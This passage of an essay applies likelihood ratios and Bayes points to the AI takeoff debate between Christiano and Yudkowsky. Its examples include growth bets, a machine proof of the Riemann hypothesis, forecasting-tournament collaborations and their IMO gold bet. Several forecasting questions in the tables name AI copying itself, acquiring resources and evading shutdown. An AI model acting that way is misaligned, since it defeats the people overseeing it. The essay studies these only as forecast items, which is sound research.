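Other people have since made growth bets with firm deadlines. *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, by the economist Bryan Caplan, and his *Explosive Growth Bet* with a forecaster named Matthew Barnett both run into the 2040s. The philosopher William MacAskill and two partners agreed to the terms of *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) with the economist Benjamin Moll and one other person in August 2026. The last column gives the probability above which each bet favours the person who expects upheaval, ignoring interest and the chance of not being paid:

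| Who expects upheaval | Event | Deadline | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill's side | US output per head rises at least 15% above its previous peak within a year | End of 2033 | 20% |
| Barnett | World output in some year exceeds its previous peak by more than 30% | Start of 2043 | 20% |
| Karnofsky | World output in some year is at least four times, or at most half, its 2024 level | End of 2044 | 17% |

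These bets will settle, but they are mostly between people who expect AI to transform the economy and people who don't. If the US economy grows by 15% in a year, that will favour Christiano over Yudkowsky, but if it doesn't, both may simply have been wrong about when powerful AI would arrive. Karnofsky's version also pays if world output halves, so a payout alone wouldn't show which view had done better. Caplan and Barnett set their stakes in shares of the S&P 500 because $2,000 would be trivial after such rapid growth.

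A better candidate came from Christiano's remark that he would be surprised if a clever innovation did more good than spending four times as much on computing power. He thought the transformer, the design behind modern language models, had exceeded that threshold on translation in 2017, with gains of roughly a factor of 100 from English to German and 10 from English to French. Unlike Yudkowsky, he didn't expect more gains that large. A few years of results could have settled the question before any AI catastrophe, but neither gave a probability. Yudkowsky worried about an idea that starts out only slightly better and reaches a factor of 4 or 10 after two years of adjustments, and Christiano worried about which measurements were established enough to count.

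Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* records the one bet the two did agree on, about the Mathematical Olympiad. It also reports that they looked for claims Yudkowsky thought very unlikely, so that he could make some surprising predictions of his own, but found no clean disagreement that would resolve "before the end of days".

### The Riemann hypothesis

They came closer with a machine proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Christiano and colleagues discussed such a proof as a possible sign that Yudkowsky was right, since an AI could prove the hypothesis without first transforming the economy. Christiano gave a one-in-three chance to an automated proof before world growth reached a sustained 7% a year, and guessed that Yudkowsky would say more than 90%. Those two numbers would have made an excellent test, favouring Yudkowsky's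 view by a factor of 2.7 if the proof came first and Christiano's by at least 6.7 if it didn't.

Yudkowsky declined the 90%. He was confident that rapid growth wouldn't come before the end of the world, but much less confident that a proof would come before then. He put the chance of a proof coming first at about 65% if the end was relatively far off, and 40% if it was about five years away, because people might not get around to it in so little time.

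On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the hypothesis. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, and that independent mathematicians verified it the next day. Sustained growth of 7% has not yet occurred, so the proof came first.

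Dividing Yudkowsky's 40% and 65% by Christiano's one in three gives ratios of 1.2 and 1.95, or between a quarter of a bit and one bit in Yudkowsky's favour. These ratios are probably slightly too high. Yudkowsky's event, a proof before the end of the world, includes proofs that arrive after rapid growth has started, so his probability for Christiano's narrower event can't have been higher and was probably a little lower. It is also unclear whether the proof counts as "automated", since nobody wrote resolution criteria in 2021. In MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge says he guided the search himself and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

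Yudkowsky reacted as if the proof were much more than one bit of evidence. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him calling the Riemann hypothesis the one mathematical result that people had named in advance as a warning of dangerously advanced AI. He argued that the methods should carry over to anything with a definite test, including making AI better at making AI. *Riemann is Good News For Alignment* (Snider, 2026) confirms that Yudkowsky had named the problem as a dangerous threshold beforehand, but disputes that the proof makes catastrophe more likely.

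In 2021, however, Yudkowsky suspected that the Riemann hypothesis might be easy for machine learning techniques that were still far from general intelligence. That was part of its appeal, because such a proof could have earned him credibility while there was still time to use it. Christiano said later in the same conversation that a proof wouldn't be that surprising. Calling an event a warning sign doesn't establish how likely it was under either view. Yudkowsky also noted that, only a week earlier, forecasters had been expecting a proof around 2035. The early date may well be better evidence than the order of events, but it is a different event, and the numbers he and Christiano exchanged didn't include a date.

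### Measurements from 2026

General measures of AI progress avoid the need to pick out one famous problem. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Models without this ability have gained 6 points a year.

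On 9 November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, against a previous best of 169. Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November reported that this beat the earlier trend. The gain equals about four months of progress at the usual pace, and within eight days Epoch AI had reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied the new score. Someone with a discontinuous view could point to the break in the trend, while someone with a continuous view could point out how small it was and how soon a competitor caught up.

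It is also not obvious which trend to use. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the index started rising 90% faster in April 2024. The time horizon measured by METR, an AI evaluation group, tracks how long a task AI systems can complete, and it started rising 40% faster that October. A speed-up doesn't contradict Christiano, who expected the efficiency of AI to double about once a year while humans did the research, about every six months once AI did most of it, and faster still after that.

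OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published in November 2026, bears more directly on their disagreement. It estimates that when the company's agents were given research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, they completed 46% without help in October, up from 23% in March. In 2021 Christiano said that AI would automate AI research gradually, before the end of the world. Yudkowsky replied that AI doing all of the research sounded like something that happens after the end of the world, and therefore doesn't happen, though he didn't want to sound too definite before he understood the claim.

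So the report seems to fit Christiano's picture somewhat better. But completing 46% of one class of task is far from doing all AI research. Christiano's test was whether AI had made the whole field progress twice as fast, and a completion rate doesn't measure that. The probabilities the two men exchanged in 2021 cover neither this completion rate nor Epoch AI's index. Without a dated probability from each side, neither measurement gives a likelihood ratio.

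## Asking both sides for probabilities before the event

The surest way to get dated probabilities is to ask for them before anyone knows the outcome. The psychologist Philip Tetlock did this with political experts for his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, using what he called "reputational bets". Each expert stated how confident they were in their own view of a situation, how likely an outcome was if that view was right, and how likely it was if a rival view was right. The ratio of the last two probabilities is the likelihood ratio, and the expert's confidence gives the prior odds, so Tetlock could calculate how much each expert's confidence should change once the outcome was known.

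Suppose an expert is 80% confident in their own view, and gives an outcome a 20% chance if that view is right and a 60% chance if the rival's is. If the outcome happens, the odds on the expert's view fall from 4:1 to 4:3, so their confidence should drop to 57%. Tetlock's experts usually moved much less than that when the result favoured the rival view. He divided them into "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big idea, and "foxes", who draw on many. Collins reports in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that foxes who were surprised by a result moved about 59% of the distance that Bayes' rule required, and hedgehogs 19%. In the example, the fox would stop at 67% and the hedgehog at 76%. In some exercises, hedgehogs moved in the wrong direction. Experts were much more willing to adjust when the result favoured their own view.

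Experts whose forecasts failed gave several reasons for not changing their minds. According to a summary of the book by CXO Advisory, an investment research service, they said that only their timing was off, that the outcome they expected had nearly happened, or that they had been unlucky. Tetlock had heard similar excuses in the 1980s. In *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs* (2007), he recalled political advisers on the left and right explaining away their wrong predictions about the Soviet Union as Gorbachev rose and the country later collapsed.

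Experts who blame a surprising outcome on bad luck or bad timing are sometimes right. But an expert who gave the outcome a 20% chance under their own view had already allowed for both, because those are the ways the outcome could happen while the view was right. Using them again as a reason not to update counts them twice. The same applies to a takeoff forecaster who loses a point and explains that the predicted jump is merely late.

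Tetlock's design also asks each expert to estimate the rival's probability. Relying on that estimate is a needless risk when the rival can give his own. For example, Christiano's guess at Yudkowsky's probability for a machine proof of the Riemann hypothesis was far too high, and using it would have exaggerated the likelihood ratio. The guess is still worth asking for, because a large gap between it and the rival's answer means somebody has misunderstood the rival's view.

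### Finding questions that divide two camps

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find a fair test. Each side has to describe the other's position accurately, and both agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute, whose members include Tetlock, ran one on AI risk in April and May 2023, after its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had found large disagreements between experts and forecasters. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, gives the full results. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, published in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2025, also discusses the project.

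The institute recruited 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Eleven were "concerned", mostly AI safety researchers, and their median probability was 25%. The other eleven were "sceptics", with a median of 0.10%. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments.

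Every two weeks each participant had a video call with somebody from the other camp. They summarised each other's views and then looked for questions whose answers, preferably available by 2030, would change their minds. The calls and an online forum produced about 250 ideas. The researchers turned the most promising into 33 questions that took participants about ten minutes each and four that took about an hour each.

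The table gives each camp's median probability for five of these events. Its ratios treat the median as the whole camp's probability, which is a simplification:

| Event | Concerned | Sceptics | Ratio if it happens | Ratio if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030, evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25 for the concerned | 1.3 for the sceptics |
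| By 2030, the computing power needed for a leading result falls a hundredfold within a month | 15% | 2% | 7.5 for the concerned | 1.2 for the sceptics |
| By 2030, AI solves one of a list of famous mathematical problems | 10% | 20% | 2 for the sceptics | 1.1 for the concerned |
| US growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 to 2030 | 25% | 10% | 2.5 for the concerned | 1.2 for the sceptics |
| By 2070, world output in some year exceeds its previous peak by more than 15% | 43% | 2% | 21.5 for the concerned | 1.7 for the sceptics |

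The list of mathematical problems includes the Riemann hypothesis. Under the resolution criteria, a panel must decide whether prompts to an AI system identified the key pieces of the solution. Given Claude's part in Alpöge's proof, the panel could reasonably say yes. If it does, the sceptics will earn exactly one Bayes point, even though they worry less about AI. The award would be small and based on ten-minute forecasts, but it would rest on a deadline, written criteria and a probability from each side for the same event, all of which the 2021 exchange about the hypothesis lacked.

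The question about computing power comes closest to the takeoff debate. Christiano said he would be surprised by an innovation worth more than a fourfold increase in computing power, and the one in the question would be worth a hundredfold increase. But such an innovation wouldn't favour the discontinuous view by 7.5 to 1, because people concerned about catastrophe can hold either view of takeoff. To get a ratio for takeoff, the institute would have to recruit people by their takeoff views and ask them the same question.

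### Recovering a ratio from conditional forecasts

The institute also asked for conditional forecasts, which are probabilities that assume some other event happens. Each participant estimated the chance of catastrophe by 2100 if a question resolved yes. The researchers then used this estimate, the participant's overall probability of catastrophe, and the probability of a yes to calculate the participant's implied chance of catastrophe if the question resolved no.

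A conditional forecast contains a likelihood ratio, even if the forecaster has never heard of one. Posterior odds equal prior odds times the likelihood ratio, so dividing by the prior odds gives

likelihood ratio = [P(V given E) / P(not V given E)] / [P(V) / P(not V)]

where V is the view or hypothesis and E is the event. For one of the long questions, about whether evaluators would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown, Rosenberg and colleagues published the figures of two participants under the aliases Yael and Blake. The ratios in the last two rows follow from the formula:

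| | Yael (concerned) | Blake (sceptic) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of catastrophe beforehand | 22.9% | 0.20% |
| Probability that the question resolves yes | 31.5% | 15% |
| Probability of catastrophe if yes | 30.5% | 0.22% |
| Probability of catastrophe if no | 19.4% | 0.196% |
| Likelihood ratio if yes | 1.48 | 1.10 |
| Likelihood ratio if no | 0.81 | 0.98 |

Yael's odds of catastrophe are 0.229/0.771, or 0.297, before the answer is known. If the answer is yes, they rise to 0.305/0.695, or 0.439. The likelihood ratio is then 0.439/0.297, or 1.48, which is a little over half a bit of evidence for catastrophe. If the answer is no, the odds fall to 0.241 and the ratio is 0.81, about a third of a bit against.

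We can use the same figures to work out how likely Yael thinks the finding is in each kind of world. Multiplying 30.5% by 31.5% gives a 9.6% chance of both the finding and a catastrophe. Dividing that by 22.9% gives a 42% chance of the finding in worlds that end in catastrophe. In the other worlds the chance is 28%, and 42/28 is roughly the same ratio. Showing forecasters these results is a useful check, because people who are comfortable with "I would go up to 30%" may be surprised by what it implies about worlds without a catastrophe.

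Yael's ratio of 1.48 measures evidence about catastrophe. Comparing Yael and Blake as forecasters requires a different ratio, between the probabilities they gave to the outcome. A yes favours Yael by 31.5/15, or 2.1, and a no favours Blake by 85/68.5, or 1.24. So if evaluators report the finding, Yael wins a full Bayes point against Blake, but by Yael's own numbers the evidence for catastrophe is worth only about half a point. Takeoff debaters often treat these as the same thing. Someone can win a bet about a benchmark by a wide margin and still consistently think the result is weak evidence about takeoff.

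A forecaster can also reuse the ratio after changing their starting probability. The only participant who began at 22.9% ended at 17.5%, after deciding that the extinction of other human species was a less bleak precedent than it had seemed. If the ratio of 1.48 still holds, a yes would now raise that person's probability to 23.9% rather than 30.5%.

The formula only works with one person's probabilities. The concerned camp's medians for this question are 25% beforehand, 25% if yes and 22.8% if no. No individual could believe all three, because a no would lower the probability and a yes wouldn't raise it. The medians can still come out this way because the middle person is different for each number. The medians are even stranger for a war between China and Taiwan, at 22% if one breaks out by 2030 and 10% if it doesn't.

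The wording of the question also matters. "What if the US government passes strict AI laws?" could mean "How much would the laws help?" or "What would you conclude if you learned that they had passed?" The laws might reduce the danger, but news of them might also mean that AI had become frightening enough to force politicians to act. A likelihood ratio requires the second reading, in which the forecaster takes account of everything the news would reveal. Rosenberg and colleagues admit that their prompt allowed both readings, though they think most participants chose the second.

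Two people may also read the same criteria and imagine different events. When asked about an AI that resists shutdown, a concerned participant may picture one that defies a powerful government, while a sceptic pictures a trivial case that only technically counts. They could then give very different conditional forecasts and yet react identically to what happened. One sceptic objected that an AI might "only barely" meet the criteria for copying itself and evading shutdown. Stricter criteria would help, as would asking separately about weak and strong versions of the event.

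### Which answers would change minds

An event can be strong evidence and still be a poor choice of question, because it almost certainly won't happen. The institute therefore ranked its questions by "value of information", the amount by which a forecaster expects their logarithmic score on the final question to improve once they learn the answer. Someone who gives catastrophe a probability p expects a score, in bits, of

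p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Yael gives the catastrophe a 22.9% probability, for an expected log score of −0.776 bits. Learning whether AI will copy itself and evade shutdown would raise that score to −0.766, averaged over the two possible answers. The answer is therefore worth 0.01 bits to Yael, or 1.35% of the 0.776 bits gained by learning whether the catastrophe will happen. Even so, this was the third most valuable question for the concerned camp among those resolving by 2030.

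Each camp's best question was about whether people it trusted would change their minds. The sceptics' question was whether the median superforecaster would come to put the risk at 5% or more, and the concerned camp's was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, including Christiano, would halve their own estimates. If the researchers did, Riley, a concerned participant, would have gone from 30% to 15%, a likelihood ratio of 2.4 against catastrophe, but seven of the nine sceptics who answered wouldn't have changed their estimates at all. Riley thought this only 20% likely and would have risen to 33.8% if it didn't happen, so the two camps would most likely have ended up further apart.

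The questions about economic growth are the most instructive for takeoff. Growth is Christiano's preferred measure, but the question about US growth of 4% a year had no value to the median member of either camp. Some participants saw no clear connection with risk, and some noted that America had grown that fast in the late 1990s. On the 2070 question, the highest probability from a sceptic was 11.2% and the lowest from a concerned participant was 15%, so a boom would be excellent evidence about which camp had forecast the economy better. But participants disagreed about what such growth would mean for risk. Ten of the 22 thought it would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make it less likely, and four thought it would make no difference. Some reasoned that an AI which produces a boom must be fairly controllable, and others that it must be powerful enough to be dangerous.

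The camps had barely converged after eight weeks, in which the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12% and the concerned median fell from 25% to 20%. Even this change may have had little to do with the discussions, because three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts credited how politicians and the public had reacted to AI since the release of GPT-4. Misunderstanding doesn't explain the remaining gap very well, because each camp could summarise the other's arguments accurately. To move from 0.12% to 20%, a sceptic would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 200, or 7.7 bits. For the median pair of opponents, the best question in the set was expected to close about 5% of the gap.

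Nobody should have hoped for much more from a single question. A sceptic at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ending up above 1%, since the possible later probabilities have to average to the present one. One sceptic noticed that their own forecast broke this rule. They thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that events over the next seven years would change their mind, almost certainly upwards, so they concluded that their probability was already too low and immediately multiplied it by ten.

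Academics who try adversarial collaboration in other fields report similar results. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed participants and found that about 34% reported some change of belief, 24% reported none and 41% called it complicated. One scholar protested that "Scientists' priors are not relevant for science!" The objection has some merit, because a likelihood ratio can be valid even if it persuades nobody. An exercise that changes neither side's views still succeeds if it produces dated probabilities to score later.

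### Conditional trees

People other than the two opponents can also suggest questions. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk. Each interviewee gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named events that would change it substantially. Each event had to be at least 10% likely, either outright or if an earlier event on the list had happened. The result is a tree in which each branch leads to a new probability of extinction.

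The researchers turned these events into 75 questions with resolution criteria, and eight forecasters, nearly all of them official superforecasters, estimated how each answer would change their minds. The researchers compared 13 of the questions with the ten most popular AI questions from two forecasting platforms, and nine of the 13 were more informative than any of the ten. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the platforms (p = 0.025). Among questions that resolve later, they were eleven times as informative, but that result wasn't statistically significant.

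The best of the new questions, about AI causing large-scale deaths followed by an ineffectual response, had 6.3% of the value of an oracle. The best platform question, about the success of a project to align superintelligent AI, had 0.28%. Part of the difference arises because platform users mostly choose questions that interest them in their own right, and nobody had selected those ten for what they revealed about extinction. The comparison is a good reason not to settle the takeoff debate with whatever question already has the most forecasts, but it doesn't show that interviews would produce questions nine times as good for takeoff.

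The panel also had only eight people, so one or two with unusual opinions could change an average considerably. The superforecasters were relatively sceptical and the experts highly concerned, so nobody can tell whether they valued different questions because of their training or because of their views. Some branches of the experts' tree rest on even fewer answers. On one, the experts judged extinction more than twice as likely if AI systems had first deprived many people of money, movement or the vote. A reader objected that such an event might frighten governments into acting and so reduce the risk. The Forecasting Research Institute replied that only four to six experts had forecast each branch, and warned against reading much into any one number.

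The 2023 collaboration had already shown how unstable these numbers can be. Participants twice estimated the probability of catastrophe if the same pair of AI disasters happened, the second of which would kill at least 100,000 people or cause at least $10 billion of damage. The concerned camp's median was 37% in the ten-minute version and 17% in the one-hour version, which came with some clarifications. The camp had started at 25%, so the disasters raised its median in the first version and lowered it in the second.

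Some researchers doubt that single probabilities suit the subject. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, argues that uncertainty about AI risk is mostly ignorance, not randomness. It gives the example of a die with one side that certainly has a star and three more that might. The chance of rolling a star is then between 1/6 and 4/6. If that were one view's probability for an event, a rival view gave it 1/3, and the event happened, the likelihood ratio could be anything from 2 to 1 against the first view to 2 to 1 in its favour. A forecaster who can honestly offer only a range should say so when making the forecast, because the midpoint of a range like this one would suggest that the event gave little or no evidence either way.

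The value-of-information scores also depend on people's predictions of how much they will change their own probabilities, and Tetlock's experts changed theirs less than they should have. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking, as questions begin to resolve in 2030, whether forecasters update as they expected. If evaluators do report an AI that can copy itself and evade shutdown, the participant now at 17.5% should rise to about 24%. They would rise only to 21% if they updated at the rate of Tetlock's foxes, and to 19% at the rate of his hedgehogs.

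## Worked example: the bet on the Mathematical Olympiad

The only bet Christiano and Yudkowsky agreed on had most of what their other disputes lacked: an event, a deadline, written rules and a dated probability from each man. Yudkowsky won it in July 2025.

The event was an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students. On each of two days, contestants have four and a half hours to solve three problems worth seven points each. A gold medal usually takes five complete solutions, though in some years four are enough.

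### From 1% to 8%

In November 2021 Yudkowsky suggested that theorem proving might advance suddenly, because he suspected that the field needed a key idea and not just more money. Christiano replied that an AI winning gold in 2024 would surprise him "at something like the 1% level". After more thought he said 2%, and put the chance by the end of 2025 at less than 4%. Yudkowsky answered "at least 16%", double the Metaculus figure a commenter had quoted to him.

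Christiano had been working from his memories of the 2008 Olympiad. He then went through the ten contests from 2011 to 2020 and asked how a very impressive automated theorem prover would have done. Gold looked unlikely in four of those years, tough but possible in another four, and quite imaginable in 2011 and 2015. His main mistake was underestimating how often four solutions were enough for gold. He raised his forecast from 4% to 8% and said he deserved to lose some points for the 4% regardless.

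In February 2022 Christiano set out the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. Yudkowsky would win if an AI built before the 2022, 2023, 2024 or 2025 Olympiad could take gold there under the contest's time limits. The terms followed the IMO Grand Challenge, an existing set of rules for AI entrants that gives no partial credit. They left out its requirement that developers publish their code, because neither man wanted to forecast that. A bronze or silver medal would earn Yudkowsky nothing unless he made a prediction about it. Christiano thought a bronze or silver much more likely than gold, at perhaps 20%.

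### The gold medals

Google DeepMind came close in 2024, when its systems AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 solved four of the six problems, enough for a silver medal. But people first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and the systems spent up to three days on some of them.

Before the 2025 contest, Christiano posted detailed rules on the Manifold page for *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a question about the bet. Manifold is a site where people trade on forecasts with play money. An AI could write its proofs in ordinary language or in a formal one. Its developers had to finalize the software and settings before the contest. They couldn't make a hundred full-length attempts and report the best, but the system itself could try many approaches at once and pick one by an automatic rule. Christiano would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible.

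Christiano also had to settle which contest counted. Some traders thought a new model should be able to win the bet by its results on the 2024 problems, provided it had never seen them. Others answered that such a model wouldn't have been built before the 2024 Olympiad. Christiano said he would judge by the 2025 contest alone.

The contest took place on 15 and 16 July 2025. On 19 July, OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had solved the first five problems within the time limits and without tools or internet access. The model scored 35 points out of 42, the threshold for gold. Three former Olympiad medallists had graded the proofs for OpenAI. Two days later, Google DeepMind announced the same score on the same five problems, as Willison (2025) reported in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*. The Olympiad's graders had marked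 DeepMind's answers, and the Olympiad's president confirmed the result.

*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) quotes the mathematician Terence Tao's warning that a team of students would do far better if they had several days, could work together, submitted only their best answers or could withdraw quietly after failing. He declined to comment on any result whose method the company hadn't disclosed beforehand. His warning is a good reason not to rank AI systems against each other, or against students, by their medals. It matters less for the bet, because Christiano's rules allowed any number of companies to try and required only one to succeed. Google's result was also officially graded, so nobody had to rely on OpenAI's marking of its own work.

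Christiano accepted the result, and the Manifold question resolved to yes. His bet with Yudkowsky was settled more clearly than most disputes about takeoff.

### How much the win was worth

The award follows directly from the two probabilities:

If an AI wins gold: log₂ (0.16 / 0.08) = 1 bit for Yudkowsky

If none does: log₂ (0.92 / 0.84) = 0.13 bits for Christiano

Christiano had published both figures in advance, rounding his own possible gain to an eighth of a bit. A reader who gave the two men even odds in 2022 should now give Yudkowsky 67%. If no AI had won gold, the same reader would now give Christiano 52%.

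The bet was never likely to reveal much, however. Suppose that Yudkowsky's 16% was exactly right. He then had a 16% chance of gaining one bit and an 84% chance of losing 0.13, so his expected gain was

0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.131 ≈ 0.05 bits

Odds of 10 to 1 require 3.3 bits of evidence. A bet like this one provides 0.05 bits on average, so it would take about 67 independent bets to reach those odds. Even then, Yudkowsky would be behind about one time in seven through bad luck.

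Christiano knew that the numbers were awkward. He would have preferred Yudkowsky to hold the more contrarian position and his own probability to be closer to 50%. Someone else had proposed looking for an event that Yudkowsky thought more likely than not. Yudkowsky replied that it would be very hard to find anything in the next five years to which he gave 75% and Christiano gave 25%. The table shows how much more such a bet would have been worth, assuming in each row that Yudkowsky's probability is correct:

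| Yudkowsky | Christiano | Bits to Yudkowsky if it happens | Bits to Christiano if it doesn't | Yudkowsky's expected gain | Bets needed for 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 8% | 1.0 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 67 |
| 67% | 33% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.33 | 10 |
| 75% | 25% | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.79 | 4 |

The first two rows give Yudkowsky the same credit if the event happens, because the likelihood ratio is 2 in both. Christiano suspected that Yudkowsky would feel entitled to more credit for the 16% forecast than for the 67% one, presumably because an unlikely success looks more impressive. Yudkowsky's penalty if the event doesn't happen is almost eight times as large in the second row.

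One commenter thought a factor of 2 was far too much for a question neither man had put much effort into, and suggested 1.05. Christiano largely agreed that observers needn't update by the full amount. He had originally written that a reader who trusted the two men equally should give Yudkowsky twice the weight if he won, but he moved this to a footnote and added that it would be reasonable not to update much.

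### Which numbers to use

If Christiano had kept to his earlier 4%, the gold medals would have given Yudkowsky two bits instead of one. But within the month Christiano replaced it with 8%, after looking at old problems and medal thresholds, not after seeing any progress in AI. He considers the 4% an ordinary case of overestimating how hard the tasks in one's own field are. Yudkowsky may also have selected for that error by betting on the claim he disagreed with most. The 8% is the fairer number because both men knew it when they set the terms.

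More seriously, the two probabilities may not have been for the same event. Yudkowsky gave 16% to "the technical capability existing by end of 2025", which he thought a company might demonstrate on past Olympiad problems that its model hadn't seen. Christiano's 8% was for an AI built before the contest. Shortly before the 2025 Olympiad, he wrote that he would probably have said 10% if developers had been allowed to attempt that year's problems until December. He would have given a much higher probability if they could have used any past Olympiad at any time.

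Under the December wording, the ratio is 16/10, or 0.7 bits. Under the wording that allowed any past Olympiad, Yudkowsky's advantage could have disappeared. Christiano's defence is that he had published his definition and Yudkowsky never corrected it. That's enough to justify scoring the bet as written, but someone using it to compare the two men's views of AI might reasonably prefer 0.7 bits. The 10% is also questionable because Christiano gave it more than three years late, after seeing AI mathematics advance faster than he had expected.

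"At least 16%" causes trouble in the other direction. It gives only a lower bound on the award, because if Yudkowsky really believed 30% or 50%, he earned more than a bit:

| Christiano | Yudkowsky | Bits to Yudkowsky for a gold | Bits to Christiano otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 16% | 2.0 | 0.19 |
| 8% | 16% | 1.0 | 0.13 |
| 10% | 16% | 0.7 | 0.10 |
| 8% | 30% | 1.9 | 0.39 |
| 8% | 50% | 2.6 | 0.88 |

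The last column shows why Yudkowsky can't claim the extra credit afterwards. A forecaster who says "at least 16%" could claim a private estimate of 50% if the event happens, gaining 2.6 bits, and fall back on the stated 16% if it doesn't, losing only 0.13. Christiano saw the problem and asked Yudkowsky to name a higher number in advance if he wanted more credit, so that Christiano would gain correspondingly more if no AI won. Christiano also emailed him, but Yudkowsky didn't raise the figure, and Christiano announced that he would treat it as "16% flat".

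The terms also did not distinguish an early gold from a late one. Yudkowsky would have earned the same bit for a gold in 2022 as he did for one in 2025, the last contest that counted. A commenter said he would update more on an earlier win, and Christiano evidently felt the same. Christiano apparently wrote, in a later comment on *I bet USD500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*, that a gold in 2023 would have led him to expect transformative AI (AI powerful enough to remake the economy) well before 2030. A separate probability for each year would have captured the difference between early and late wins, but neither man gave a full set.

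### The hardest problem

Christiano was most confident that machines would fail at the hardest Olympiad problems, and a gold medal was a noisy test of that. Brute calculation can often solve geometry problems, as well as some inequalities and equations. He thought that over four contests an AI would probably get at least one set of problems that happened to suit it. He therefore also forecast a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at any Olympiad from 2022 to 2025.

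He would have preferred to choose the hardest problem after seeing each paper, but he committed to a rule. The rule selects problem 6 by default. It selects problem 3 instead if problem 6 is geometry, or if problem 3 is combinatorics (counting and arranging things) and problem 6 is algebra.

In 2024 the rule selected problem 3, because it was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra. AlphaProof solved problem 6 but not problem 3, so under the rule it did not achieve the feat that Christiano had called 4% likely. Its solution to problem 6 would probably have missed the time limit anyway, since Google DeepMind, as quoted by Willison, said that only one of the four solutions came within minutes.

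In 2025, problem 3 was number theory and problem 6 was combinatorics, so the rule selected problem 6. Neither OpenAI's model nor Google's solved it.

The event to which Christiano gave a 4% chance therefore never happened, but he gained no Bayes points against Yudkowsky, who gave no probability for it. If Yudkowsky had said 12%, Christiano would have gained log₂(0.96/0.88), or about an eighth of a bit. Others had disagreed with the forecast. One commenter expected an AI to solve the hardest problem before one won gold, since the Olympiad's organisers don't care whether a problem is easy for machines. A former jury member for a similar contest thought the two forecasts should be much further apart than 4% and 8%, because a program built for geometry and equations could win gold without being able to solve hard combinatorics problems. The jury member was closer to the truth about which would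 come first, although the winning systems were general language models, not specialised solvers.

A more detailed bet could have produced a noticeably smaller award. In 2021 Christiano suggested a side bet on whether a gold-winning AI would solve all six problems. He put the chance at about 20% and guessed that Yudkowsky might say 50%, expecting AI to jump straight past the human level. Apply those percentages to the final forecasts and compare the probabilities of what actually happened, a gold without a perfect score:

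Christiano: 0.08 × 0.80 = 6.4%

Yudkowsky: 0.16 × 0.50 = 8%

The ratio is 1.25, or a third of a bit. Yudkowsky would have gained less because, on this guess, he had put half of his 16% on a more dramatic result. The calculation can't replace the one-bit award, because it depends on Christiano's guess about Yudkowsky, and his guess about the Riemann hypothesis was far off. But it shows how much the size of an award can depend on how the bettors define the event.

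### What a gold medal meant for takeoff

Christiano also wrote beforehand how an AI winning gold would change his view of takeoff: "Maybe I'd move from a 30% chance of hard takeoff to a 50% chance". He didn't define hard takeoff there, but he presumably meant world output doubling in one year without an earlier four-year doubling. In the 2021 discussions he had given that a probability of about 30%, and had given 10% to 20% to the "crazier world" that Yudkowsky imagined.

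The likelihood ratio in this conditional forecast is even odds divided by odds of 0.3 to 0.7, which gives 2.3, or 1.2 bits in favour of a hard takeoff. Combined with his 8% for a gold medal, it also implies how likely he thought the medal was in each kind of world:

P(gold given hard takeoff) = 0.50 × 0.08 / 0.30 ≈ 13%

P(gold given no hard takeoff) = 0.50 × 0.08 / 0.70 ≈ 6%

If no AI had won, his probability of a hard takeoff should have fallen from 30% to about 28%. These numbers are coherent, and the 13% is close to Yudkowsky's 16%. But the ratio is sensitive to how the "maybe" is read. A move to 40% instead of 50% would imply a ratio of only 1.6.

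This 2.3 and the factor of 2 that Yudkowsky earned measure different things, as the two numbers did for Yael and Blake. They are similar here largely by coincidence, so one does not confirm the other. A third number from the same post is easy to confuse with both. Christiano said that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, which is a likelihood ratio of exactly 2. But that is evidence that powerful AI will come sooner, which could happen along a perfectly smooth trend.

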